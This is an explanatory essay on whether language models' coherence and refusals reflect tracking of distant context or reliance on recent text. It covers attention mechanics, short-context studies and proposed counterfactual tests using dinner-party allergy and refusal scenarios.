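# Does a Language Model's Coherence Come from Tracking the Context or from Local Momentum?

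## What does a language model have to go on when it picks the next word?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given some words, it computes how probable every possible next word is, a simple rule picks one, and the process repeats. Chatbots, coding assistants and automated agents all run on this loop. Their output is usually coherent. Characters keep their names, arguments reach conclusions, and an assistant that declines a dangerous request in one message tends to decline it in the next. The model may do this by tracking everything that came before, including facts that changed along the way. Or it may mostly continue from the last few sentences and its own earlier output, which would usually look much the same because most text does continue from its last few sentences. To tell the two apart, we need to know something about what information the model has when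 it chooses a word and how it uses that information.

### One token at a time

The unit is the token, a word or piece of a word. Write $x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}$ for the tokens so far. The model's output is a probability for each token in its vocabulary,

$$p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The network gives each candidate a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for *all*, *the*, *your* and *that* become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

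A decoding rule then chooses the next token from these probabilities. Always taking the most likely token (greedy decoding) gives generic and often repetitive text, so most systems sample, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, which divides the scores before the softmax, adjusts how random the draw is. In Jurafsky and Martin's toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of *all* from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. Because the decoding rule is not part of the network, repetition that looks like momentum may come partly from the sampling settings.

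The chosen token joins the input. If it was *all*, the model next computes a distribution for what follows "So long and thanks for all", and *the* now gets a probability of 0.77. A model that works this way is called autoregressive because it conditions each token on the text so far, including the tokens it has just produced. The basic loop has no step for going back, so the model can repair a bad sentence only by writing another one.

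At each step, the model has two sources of information. One is the network's weights, numbers learned in training that stay fixed during a conversation. The other is the context window, the text the model can take into account at one step, which in current systems can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. Anything specific to the conversation must come from this window, which holds the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, any documents the user has pasted in, and the model's own replies.

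Developers train the model's weights in stages. Training only on text prediction produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Jurafsky and Martin give an example in which an early GPT model responded to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old". That is a plausible next line in a list of such requests, but it does not answer the request. Developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on instructions paired with suitable responses, on pairs of responses of which people or other models preferred one, and on problems whose answers a program can check. Some of this data pairs harmful requests with refusals, which teaches the model to refuse. This trained behaviour is the first kind of guardrail. The model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other text, as a run of tokens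 that are probable given the context. The second kind of guardrail is an external filter, a separate program (often a smaller classifier) that inspects the request or the reply and can block it. When a product declines to answer, users cannot always tell from the message which kind was responsible.

### How earlier text reaches the next prediction

Most current language models descend from the transformer, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention is the only operation in a layer that moves information from one position to another; the others process each position separately. Anything the model draws from earlier text must therefore come through attention.

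For the current position $t$, the layer multiplies the vector by a learned matrix to get a query, $q_t$. For every position $s$ up to and including $t$, it uses two other learned matrices to get a key, $k_s$, and a value, $v_s$. The query and a key together determine how much weight a position receives, and the value is what that position contributes:

$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, v_s .$$

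Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a range where training works well. The output $o_t$ is a weighted average of the values. The weights $a_{t,s}$ add up to 1, and their sum over any stretch of text is that stretch's attention mass.

Suppose there are only three tokens in view and their scores are 2, 0 and 0. The weights come to about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The formula contains no separate term for distance, so the first token gets its 0.79 whether it stands two places back or two thousand. Position does enter indirectly. The original transformer adds a position signal to each token's vector, because otherwise word order would be invisible to it, and training can use that signal to favour nearby tokens. But that is something a model may learn. The original design does not impose it. (A longer text does bring more tokens to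 share the same total weight.)

A layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, side by side, each with its own matrices. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads in each attention operation and stacks of six layers. Modern networks are much larger. Even a research model of about 0.7 billion parameters, trained by Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) for *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, has 30 layers with 20 query heads each, which makes 600 separate weightings of the context for every token. Heads can specialise. Jurafsky and Martin describe some that connect a mention of a person to an earlier mention of the same person, such as *her* to *she*, which is the kind of link a reader needs to follow a story.

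Multiple layers give earlier text a second, indirect route to the current word. By the second layer, the vector at each position already contains information from earlier positions. A fact on page one can therefore reach the current word directly or through a sentence on page ten that depended on it.

A standard transformer can reach every token in its window at every step, in a single operation. The architecture gives it access to page one even when its output ignores something there.

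### Designs with a shorter reach

Full attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Designers have therefore looked for substitutes that need less computation.

Sliding-window attention uses the same formula but sums only over the most recent $w$ tokens. Information from older tokens can still reach the current one through the tokens in between, moving at most $w-1$ positions per layer. With a window of 128, a fact 10,000 tokens back would need at least 79 such layers to reach the current token, unless the text had repeated it closer.

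Recurrent designs keep no list of past tokens at all. They fold each new token into a state of fixed size. One of the simpler versions that Qiao and colleagues tested updates its state by

$$S_t = \gamma S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}$$

and reads from it by multiplying the state by the query. The number $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so each token's contribution fades with every step; at $\gamma = 0.99$, a token 1,000 places back keeps about 0.004% of its original strength. More elaborate versions make the fading depend on the input. One of them, Gated DeltaNet, also removes what the state holds under a key before writing a new value there. In all of them the whole past can leave a trace, but no past token remains as a separate item to retrieve.

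Many recent models are hybrids. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) classified the attention designs of publicly documented models. None of their six records from 2022 and 2023 was a hybrid, but 17 of the 27 from 2026 were. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a model with three sliding-window layers for every full-attention layer. Hybrids keep some full-attention layers to protect performance on long texts. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), earlier work had found that very small windows, or too few full-attention layers, can badly hurt that performance. In the small hybrids that Qiao and colleagues trained, the full-attention layers did most of the long-range retrieval.

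Tan and colleagues compared eleven leading open-weight models, and all of them have some way to retrieve individual earlier tokens. Several use sparse attention, which selects a subset of past tokens for each query instead of weighing them all, so it can leave out a relevant token. The comparison does not cover closed models, but for the open ones at least, a complete lack of access to distant text is unlikely to explain much.

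### Access, use and tracking

If a model has a window of a million tokens, we still need evidence that it takes all of them into account, and separate evidence that it keeps track of how things stand on the last page. People often infer the first ability from the size of the window, and then the second from the first.

Suppose a character in a story, Anna, puts a key in a drawer on page one, moves it to her coat on page twelve, and reaches for it on page forty. The model has access to the key's history if both earlier sentences are in its context window and the network has some path from them to the current word. Access is a property of the design, so one can check it without running the model.

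Use is a fact about behaviour. Call the distant passage $f$, and let $f'$ be a version with one detail changed. The model uses that detail if

$$p(x_t \mid \dots f \dots) \neq p(x_t \mid \dots f' \dots)$$

with everything else identical. This is a weak condition. An irrelevant remark on page three may shift the probabilities too, and to no good purpose.

Context tracking requires more than using distant text. The output has to depend in the right way on the relevant information, including later changes. If the key is in the drawer on page one but in the coat by page forty, the model should then assign high probability to the coat. A model that sends Anna to the drawer has used information from page one but has lost track of the key.

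Experiments can test separately whether a model can retrieve information from its context and whether it uses that information. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted thousands of irrelevant tokens between the facts and the question in short problems. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, could still recite the facts and the question perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy fell by 24.2% compared with the short versions. In one sample answer, to a tiny algebra problem with 25,000 blank spaces in the middle, the model wrote that $x_2$ equals 100 and then, a few lines later, that it did not have the value of $x_2$. The size of the drop can't be assumed to hold for today's models, but the results show that perfect recitation does not guarantee use. Distance doesn't fully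 explain the error in the algebra answer, since the value the model overlooked was by then in its own recent output.

A model also might not learn during training to use all the text it can access. Qiao and colleagues found that hybrids with a large local window were slower to develop long-range retrieval. Their explanation is that when the nearby text already predicts the next token well, training puts little pressure on the model to learn to use more distant text.

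### Two senses of local momentum

"Local momentum" is an umbrella term here, and it covers two habits that need separate names. Recency reliance is predicting from the last few dozen or few hundred tokens and neglecting relevant earlier ones. Response persistence is continuing the course of one's own previous output when the context calls for a change. (The phrase has another use in psycholinguistics. Barenholtz (2026), in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, applies it to human writing, which people plan a few words at a time and which therefore tends to keep moving in one direction for short stretches. That is a property of text, though it helps explain why recent words are such good predictors.)

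Recency reliance concerns where information sits in the context, while response persistence concerns who wrote it. The attention formula treats a user's tokens and the model's own the same way, although chat systems insert markers that show whose turn it is. During pretraining, the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. Jurafsky and Martin explain that at every position it receives the true preceding text, regardless of what it predicted. Later training that rewards the model's complete answers does expose it to its own output.

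A language model can also copy from earlier text. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that about 60% of the tokens in a popular training corpus occur earlier in their 4,000-token context, a count that presumably includes commas and words like *the*. Training on such text should make a model good at repeating what is already in its context, which helps when the context is correct but also makes it easy to repeat an error.

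A model can show response persistence without recency reliance. Suppose a model helping to plan a trip writes early on that a museum closes on Mondays. Four thousand tokens later, the user pastes in the museum's own notice, which gives Tuesday as the closing day, and asks for a final schedule. The model still keeps Monday free of museums. This is response persistence, and it is the opposite of recency reliance, because the model followed its own earlier sentence instead of the notice just before the question, which a system relying only on recent text would have followed.

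In a second case, the notice comes at the start of the conversation, the model writes nothing about closing days, and four thousand tokens about restaurants follow. If the model then schedules the museum visit for a Tuesday, a likely cause is that it relied on recent text, since it had made no earlier statement to stick to. Better use of distant text would help here, but it might make the first case worse, because the model's own mistaken sentence is part of the distant text.

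## Why might coherent or cautious text come from momentum, and what would show it?

In the December 2025 HackerNoon article *Zeno's Paradox and the Problem of AI Tokenization*, a writer with the handle aborschel argued that language models do not retain what they were asked. The argument starts from the fact that models produce text one token at a time. In HackerNoon's podcast *Machine Learning Tech Brief*, aborschel says that each step rests "only on the immediate past" and that the output "looks like coherence, but it's often just momentum without memory".

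If each token depends on the fragment just before it, the argument goes, the model never returns to the user's original input. Small errors get in, later tokens build on them, and the text drifts away from the request even though each step fits the one before. The same argument covers caution. Because each prediction follows from the preceding tokens, aborschel writes, "it can look like there's some kind of guardrail in place", when the model is guessing without context. On this account, safety training and moderation do reduce harmful output, but they work outside the prediction loop. The remedy would be a check inside the model that keeps comparing new text with the original input.

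As evidence, aborschel offers an experiment that anyone can repeat. One model copies a nonsense sentence, a second model copies that copy, and the experimenter compares the result with the original. Punctuation moves and words change, although the article doesn't give counts. But even frequent changes would not support the argument. The second model never receives the original sentence, so it could not refer back to it under any design. The first model has the sentence a few dozen tokens away, well within any reasonable definition of the immediate past, so if it miscopies, it has failed to use recent text.

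### Which premises hold

Attention in a standard transformer reaches the whole context window at every step, so the claim about the immediate past is false for these models. The model loses access to the user's request only if the conversation has outgrown the window or the product has trimmed the conversation. A system that never returned to its starting point could not produce the near-perfect recitation that Du and colleagues found.

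Two smaller claims in the article also need correcting. The first contrasts language models with image enhancers, which process the entire frame at every pass. A transformer also processes the entire text so far. Although it can't revise earlier tokens, we would need experiments to tell whether this makes errors accumulate. The second claim is that safety training works outside the loop. An external filter does, but fine-tuning changes the weights that compute every prediction.

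The article's description would fit an n-gram model, an older design that predicts each word from the few before it. Any model with a fixed window is technically a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on a limited stretch of its past. But a window of a million tokens can hold several novels, so we learn very little about momentum from calling a model a Markov chain.

A weaker premise does survive: nothing forces a model to use the distant text it can reach. Pretraining minimises the average loss

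$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

in which a word that hinges on page one has the same weight as a comma. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) puts forward the hypothesis that most text needs only a short stretch of context, which would skew training heavily toward local dependencies. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) makes the practical point that training on long documents does not by itself make a model use long contexts reliably.

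There is a theorem behind this. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, compared an ideal predictor that knows the whole past with the best predictor that sees only the last $\ell$ tokens. Let $I$ be the mutual information between past and future, roughly the number of bits one saves in describing the future by knowing the past. On average, the short-memory predictor then falls short of the ideal one by at most

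$$\frac{I}{\ell} \text{ bits per token.}$$

If the past carries 100 bits of information about the future, a predictor that sees only the last 1,000 tokens has a loss at most 0.1 bits per token higher, on average, than one that sees the whole past. Intuitively, a token that is badly predicted because earlier context is missing reveals something about that context. The token is then part of the recent text, where it helps with later predictions. Since there are only 100 bits to reveal, the missing context can't keep causing bad predictions for long.

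Sharan and colleagues give the extreme case of a source that repeats one long binary string forever. Suppose the string is random and a million bits long. The pattern repeats only every million bits, but a predictor that has learned the string needs only a few dozen recent bits to find its place in it. They read their result as partly negative. In language, where long-range dependencies matter, a system can lower its average error a lot by guessing words like "a" and "the", so low average error is a poor sign that it has captured those dependencies.

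The theorem shows only that low loss doesn't imply long memory. It doesn't show that real networks rely on short memory. The amount of data the ideal short-memory predictor needs can grow exponentially with $\ell$, and looking up a name on page one may well be easier for a network than predicting without it.

### How much does training reward distant text?

Training does reward the use of distant context somewhat. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how well four models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters predicted real text as the context grew. On a large web corpus, predictions were still improving at around 10,000 characters, or some 2,000 tokens, so a model that used only the last paragraph would have a higher training loss. Part of the gain came from a growing share of tokens becoming almost perfectly predictable, and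 the rest came from slightly better predictions of the other tokens. For poetry, however, predictions seemed to level off.

Distant text improves predictions only slightly, though, and models are slow to learn to use it. Scheibner and colleagues trained one of the four models themselves and tested it at intervals during training. Its predictions from short contexts soon came close to their final quality, while its predictions from long contexts improved much more slowly. A model can therefore write locally good text for much of its training before it gets the full benefit of distant text.

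Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, proved something more optimistic. Imagine a checker, a small program that reads the text so far together with the next $k$ tokens and outputs 1 when it finds a broken rule. Run it on real documents, and then on a model's continuations of the same openings. The difference in how often it outputs 1, averaged over all positions, is the checker's advantage, $a$. Whenever some checker has an advantage, there is a way to improve the model: make the continuations that the checker flags less likely. Cao and Vempala show that this lowers the loss by at least

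$$\frac{a^2}{4k} \text{ per token.}$$

Suppose we train a model to the lowest loss possible for its size, then train a slightly larger one. If the loss falls by less than $\varepsilon^2/4k$, no checker below a certain size can have an advantage greater than $\varepsilon$ against the first model. This holds even if nobody builds the checker or shows it to the model. A checker may read the entire opening, so its rule could be "do not serve nuts to the guest who is allergic to them", however far back the allergy was mentioned.

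This is a real reason to expect next-token prediction to produce context tracking. The proof covers recurrent networks and assumes that training finds the lowest loss available, which ordinary training does not guarantee. A more important limit here is that the guarantee is an average over positions. Take $k = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, which already impose the severe condition that the larger model improve the loss by less than 0.00000025 per token. Suppose that only one position in 10,000 has, within the next 100 tokens, a word that depends on an allergy mentioned much earlier. A model that got all of these cases wrong would give the checker an advantage of about 0.0001, a hundredth of what the theorem rules out. Very low loss therefore rules out common mistakes but not rare ones, even if they are serious, so Cao and Vempala's result is compatible with that of Sharan and colleagues.

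Assistants also get training that base models do not. Sharan and colleagues suggested scoring a predictor only at chosen points, so that it could not score well just by predicting easy words, and likened this to training on question answering. Much of the assistants' extra training is similar because it rewards whole answers. It should push a model harder toward using distant facts, at least where the training tasks depend on them.

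### The argument, repaired

A transformer can use all the text in its context window, but training mostly rewards predictions that nearby text already supports, so the model may learn to use distant facts only some of the time. This rarely shows in ordinary text, because recent sentences and distant facts usually support the same continuation. A coherent page or a series of appropriate refusals is therefore weak evidence that the model is tracking the context.

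A sensible continuation of an ordinary passage is weak evidence that a model tracks the context. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model that tracks the context continues ordinary passages sensibly 99% of the time, and a model running on momentum does so 95% of the time. One sensible continuation then favours tracking by a factor of 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Twenty in a row, if they are independent, favour it by a factor of about 2.3. Now suppose the last few sentences of a passage suggest the wrong answer, and the tracking model succeeds 95% of the time and the momentum model 10%. A single success there favours tracking by a factor of 9.5, so testing a few well-chosen conflicts would distinguish the two models faster than reading more ordinary output.

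The repaired argument implies nothing about how much current models rely on momentum. It would hold even if they all tracked the context perfectly, because ordinary text would still be poor evidence that they did.

### Do readers supply the coherence?

An older argument also holds that fluent text misleads, but it attributes much of the error to the reader. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages over an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and eventually cuts in and poses as one of them. It handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus answers "Cool idea, great job!" because that reply has followed similar messages before, and she may well take it as a comment on her design. But when a bear attacks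 her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and the intentions that people use them to convey, $M \subseteq E \times I$. They argue that the octopus in their thought experiment, which has seen only expressions, cannot work out the intentions however many expressions it collects, and neither can a model trained only on text. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) extended this argument to models such as GPT-3 in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argue that people make sense of language by forming a picture of whoever produced it, even when the producer has no intentions, so coherence "is in fact in the eye of the beholder".

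The "stochastic parrot" argument sounds like the momentum argument, and people often confuse the two. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates at least seven claims that go under the name "stochastic parrot" and counts as refuted the claim that language models are just Markov chains over tokens. A commenter objects that the 2021 paper never made that claim. This seems right, since Bender, Gebru and colleagues contrast n-gram models, which usually use five words or fewer, with transformers, which "capture much larger windows". Their complaint is about meaning, and a longer memory would not answer it. An octopus that remembered every message could track who was allergic to what without knowing what a nut is, while a person who knows what a nut is can still forget who is allergic.

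Both arguments imply that an impression of coherence is poor evidence, and Bender and Koller could cite experiments that support this. BERT, an early transformer, did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. Researchers then added versions of the test items with one part negated, so that telltale words no longer favoured one answer. BERT's score dropped to chance, which showed that its earlier success had depended on those words.

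The reply to Bender and Koller is that a model may need to represent what text describes in order to predict it well. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested this with Karel, a teaching language whose commands steer a robot around a grid. They trained a transformer on 500,000 short programs, each preceded by five pairs of grids showing the state before and after the program ran. The training text never showed where the robot was in between. Given new pairs of grids, the model wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time.

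Jin and Rinard then trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle from the model's internal activations as it wrote. The best probe scored about 82%. But the activations might hold only a record of the commands, from which the probe computed the robot's movements. As a control, they gave the commands different meanings and trained new probes to read the states that would have resulted. If the activations held only a record of the commands, these probes should have done about as well. They did worse, which suggests that the model was representing the robot's actual state.

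About a fifth of the way through training, this model wrote the same nine commands to pick up a marker whatever the grids contained, which is momentum in a pure form. Later its programs became varied, but accuracy rose only from about 10% to 25%. Over the last quarter of training, accuracy climbed past 90%. The same training objective produced repetition first, then plausible-looking code, and only after that code that did what the grids required.

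Jin and Rinard's result answers only part of Bender and Koller's case. Bender and Koller had conceded that a collection of code containing tests, which pair inputs with outputs, would give a learner partial access to meaning, but they thought developers would have to equip the learner to interpret the tests. Jin and Rinard used an off-the-shelf network without equipping it in this way. Their text did pair programs with effects, so the experiment doesn't test the broader claim about text that has no such pairing. The result also bears on momentum, because it shows that next-token training can lead a model to follow a changing situation. But the programs had only about ten commands, so nearly all the context was nearby.

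### Changing one distant fact

We can test whether a particular model tracks a particular fact from much earlier in the text without settling what understanding is. In a counterfactual edit test, we change that fact, keep the recent text identical, and see whether the output changes as it should.

Take a long conversation about a dinner party. Near the beginning is the line "Maya has a serious nut allergy." Thousands of tokens about seating, wine and parking follow. The last 500 tokens contain nothing about nuts or allergies and end with "For dessert, Maya will have the". The thing to measure is the probability that the model goes on with "almond cake". Writing $c$ for the context, and treating each word as one token, this is

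$$p(\text{almond cake} \mid c) = p(\text{almond} \mid c)\; p(\text{cake} \mid c, \text{almond}).$$

The test needs four versions of the conversation. In the "allergy" version, the early line is the same as above. In the "no allergy" version, it reads "Maya has a spare folding chair." In the "unrelated edit" version, it reads "Maya has a serious chess habit", to measure how much any change of that size moves the probability. In the "ruled out" version, the allergy line stays, but a later message adds that a specialist has ruled out the allergy and Maya can eat nuts. That message comes before the last 500 tokens, and the other versions have a neutral sentence of the same length in its place.

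The text in between has to be fixed in advance. If the model wrote new replies in each version, it might promise a nut-free menu halfway through. The versions would then differ in more than one fact, and the promise could put a reminder of the allergy much closer to the final question.

The probabilities below are invented. They show what three kinds of model would produce.

| Version | Context tracking | Keyword sensitivity | Recency reliance |
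|---|---|---|---|
| No allergy | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Unrelated edit | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Allergy | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Allergy ruled out | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

A model that tracks the context almost stops suggesting almond cake when Maya is allergic, and resumes when the specialist finds that she isn't. A keyword-sensitive model also reacts to the allergy, so it would pass a test with only the "allergy" and "no allergy" versions. But it keeps avoiding almond cake after the specialist's verdict, because the words "nut" and "allergy" are still in the text. A model that relies on recent text gives nearly the same probability in all four versions, because the last 500 tokens are the same. The "unrelated edit" row checks whether an edit unrelated to the allergy also lowers the probability. If the chess habit had also cut it to 0.05, the drop after the allergy line would be weak evidence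 that the model was responding to the allergy.

One can express the recovery as a single number. Convert each probability to log-odds, $\lambda = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so that changes near zero count properly, and compute

$$R = \frac{\lambda_{\text{ruled out}} - \lambda_{\text{allergy}}}{\lambda_{\text{no allergy}} - \lambda_{\text{allergy}}}.$$

In the table, $R$ is about 0.96 for context tracking and 0 for keyword sensitivity. It isn't meaningful for recency reliance because there was hardly any drop to recover from. A value somewhat below 1 is not necessarily a fault, since a considerate host might avoid almonds for a while even after learning that they are safe to serve.

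Getting about the same probability all four times does not prove that the model relies on recent text, because it may not connect almonds with nuts, or it may ignore allergies wherever they appear. So the tester should also move the allergy line into the last 500 tokens. If almond cake then becomes unlikely, the model can apply the fact when it is close, and the fact's original position was the obstacle. If the probability stays at 0.29, distance is not the cause. Asking the model directly whether Maya has any allergies would separately show whether it can retrieve the fact.

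A model could also pass all four versions with a simple rule, such as following whichever line about allergies came last. Adding a second guest can detect this. In the first version, the early line attributes the allergy to Maya and the later message clears Tom of his. The second version swaps the two names. Both versions contain the same words, and in both the last relevant line clears someone of an allergy. Only a model that tracks who has the allergy will drop Maya's almond cake in the first version and allow it in the second.

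A tester would need many such stories, with different facts, wordings and distances, because the result from one dinner party may depend on the details of that story. For many commercial models, the probabilities aren't available. The tester can instead estimate them by sampling replies and counting, though with 200 replies and a true rate of 30%, the standard error is still about three percentage points. If an assistant writes out its reasoning first and restates the allergy there, its final answer can rely on that recent text, although the model must have used the distant line to write the restatement.

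The table has no column for response persistence, because the model has not yet written anything about dessert. To test for it, put a dessert plan with almond cake in the conversation before anyone mentions the allergy, in one version as the model's own message and in another as the user's. If the model sticks to the plan more often when the plan is its own, authorship is making the difference. Kelly (2026), in *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, proposes a related measure,

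$$A = \frac{R_{\text{out}}}{R_{\text{in}}},$$

where $R_{\text{in}}$ is a model's resistance to entering a pattern of behaviour and $R_{\text{out}}$ its resistance to leaving it. If one mention of an allergy starts a nut-free menu and it takes three clear corrections to end it, $A$ is about 3. Kelly reports no measurements. And a high value would need careful reading in a case like this one, since serving nuts to an allergic guest is much worse than withholding them from a healthy one, which is a good reason to be slow in dropping the precaution.

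### The same test for a refusal

A test of a guardrail keeps the final request the same and varies the distant context that determines whether it is harmful. Suppose the last 500 tokens end with "Write a friendly message that gets Dana to say where she'll be on Friday night." In the harmless version, the user explained early on that Dana's friends are planning a surprise party. In the harmful version, the user mentioned being under a court order to stay away from Dana. A third version changes only an irrelevant detail of the party. The fourth keeps the alarming mention of a court order but makes it harmless, because Dana has won the order against a former partner and the party is to celebrate.

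The measure is now the share of replies that refuse. A model that tracks the context might refuse 90% of the time when the court order is against the user and 2% of the time otherwise (again, invented figures). A keyword-sensitive model would refuse in both versions that mention a court order. A model that relies on recency would refuse at about the same rate in all four versions, whether high or low. It might turn away the friends or help the stalker, depending on how the last message sounds, and someone who only saw it refuse the stalker would think the guardrail worked.

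The correction in the refusal test is harder to trust than the one in the dessert test, because a user who says the court order was a misunderstanding may be lying, while nobody has an obvious motive to misreport the specialist's verdict on Maya's allergy. A model that keeps refusing after the correction may be showing reasonable distrust, so the fourth version makes the order innocent from the start. The shared text should also contain no earlier refusal, because response persistence could produce the next one. The tester also has to know whether an external filter is at work, because a filter that reads only the latest message would give the same flat result as recency reliance, even if the model behind it had tracked the whole context.

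## How much text can be predicted from the last few dozen words?

Momentum can pass for understanding only if the last few sentences are usually enough to predict the next word. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues measured how often they are. They showed a language model the last 32 tokens before some point in a real document and checked whether it predicted the token that came next. If it did not, they lengthened the excerpt step by step until it did. The length at which the model first succeeds is the minimal context length of that prediction. Write $s$ for the text so far, $s_{-\ell}$ for its last $\ell$ tokens, $t$ for the true next token, and $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ for the probabilities of the model's two likeliest candidates. Then

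$$\mathrm{MCL}(s \mid t) = \min\{\ell : \text{the likeliest token given } s_{-\ell} \text{ is } t \text{ and } p_{(1)} - p_{(2)} \ge 0.2\}.$$

The gap of 0.2 is meant to exclude lucky guesses. A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.45 and another token 0.35 needs more text, because the gap is only 0.1.

The models were LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B, all open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The shorter texts, of up to 1,000 tokens, were Reddit stories, news articles and Wikipedia articles. The longer ones, of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens, were US government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters. Each of the six datasets contributed 10,000 predictions, 100 from each of 100 documents.

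Vakilian and colleagues' headline finding is that 75–80% of these predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens, or about 70 words. Their results section gives a higher figure, roughly 80–90%. For LLaMA-3-8B, 75.2% of predictions in government reports needed no more than 96 tokens, and 80.5% of those in news articles needed no more than 64. Predictions that need more text are steadily rarer but still occur. In the long documents, each doubling of the required length makes them about three to four times as rare.

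The pattern held in seven other languages, in Python code, in mathematical and medical texts, and in two somewhat newer models. It was slightly stronger in text that a reasoning model had written while working through problems. Results were very similar for tokens that start a word, continue a word or make up a whole word, which suggests that the pattern doesn't arise just because tokenization splits long words into pieces and the later pieces are easy to guess.

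### Comparing all the probabilities

Minimal context length depends only on whether the model's top candidate is right. Suppose a model gives *garden* a probability of 0.9 and *kitchen* 0.1 when it sees only the last 96 tokens, but 0.6 and 0.4 when it sees the full text. If the next word is *garden*, 96 tokens are enough by this measure. But the earlier text makes *kitchen* four times as likely, so a system that samples its words would write it more often.

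Vakilian and colleagues therefore defined a second measure, the distributionally aware minimal context length. It is the shortest excerpt from which the model's probabilities for the next token come close to those it computes from the full text. They measured closeness by the Jensen-Shannon distance. For two distributions $p$ and $r$ with average $q = (p+r)/2$, this is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, r) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x r(x)\ln\frac{r(x)}{q(x)}}.$$

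This measure is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. In the garden example it is about 0.25, above both limits that Vakilian and colleagues tried, 0.1 and 0.2. So by this measure the prediction needs more than 96 tokens.

By the second measure, many more predictions depend on distant text. With LLaMA-3-8B, the share of predictions in government reports that required only the last 96 tokens fell from 75% by the first measure to 36% by the second. The share that required only the last 64 tokens fell from 81% to 45% for news and from 78% to 32% for Wikipedia.

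The choice between the two figures depends on what one wants to know. Minimal context length misses cases like *kitchen*, where the earlier text makes a different continuation plausible. The distance-based figure also counts shifts that no reader would notice, such as a slight preference for *but* over *however*, and it depends on the limit chosen. With the stricter limit of 0.1, far more predictions needed long excerpts, and many of those in shorter texts needed nearly the whole text.

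### What the 75–80% leaves out

The sample for the first measure contains only predictions that the model got right, with confidence, from the full text. Vakilian and colleagues chose it because they were using the models to measure language, which works only where the models are accurate. But the filter removes every case in which the model had a distant fact available and failed to use it, which is the failure that matters most here. It also removes places where a writer could have continued in many ways. The headline figure is therefore a share of the easier predictions, and the share for all text could be quite different.

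A short minimal context also doesn't show that the model ignored the rest of the text. Take Anna's key again, and suppose page forty reads "Anna felt for the key in her coat pocket, but there was nothing in her". The last dozen words are enough to predict *coat*, but the model may still be drawing on page twelve, where she put the key there. Hiding page twelve would not reveal this, because the nearby sentence contains the same information. To find out which passage the model relies on, one has to make the two conflict, as the counterfactual edit test does.

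The texts were also at most 7,000 tokens long, so retrieval from hundreds of thousands of tokens back needs tests of its own.

### A reply of 400 tokens

Suppose a 400-token reply, about 300 words, has the mix that Vakilian and colleagues found, with 75–80% of its tokens requiring at most the previous 96 tokens of context. A system with access to only those 96 would have enough context for 300 to 320 of the reply's tokens. The other 80 to 100 would require more.

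The remaining tokens would still read fluently. Suppose a model is summarising a long lease and has written "the tenant must give". Nearby text is enough to predict that a length of time comes next, followed by *notice*. Whether it is two months or three depends on a clause thousands of tokens back. A model that has lost track of the clause will still write a number because the sentence needs one. "Two months' notice" reads as well as "three months' notice", so someone who hasn't read the lease couldn't tell if the number was wrong.

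Distant text probably matters most for predicting the words used to describe who did what, and how many. Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference*, gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, between 1 and 1,023 tokens of context. Going from 2 tokens to the longest context improved its predictions for every kind of word, but most for proper nouns, nouns, verbs, numerals and adjectives. Much of this gain must come from nearby words, though, because two tokens don't cover even the current sentence.

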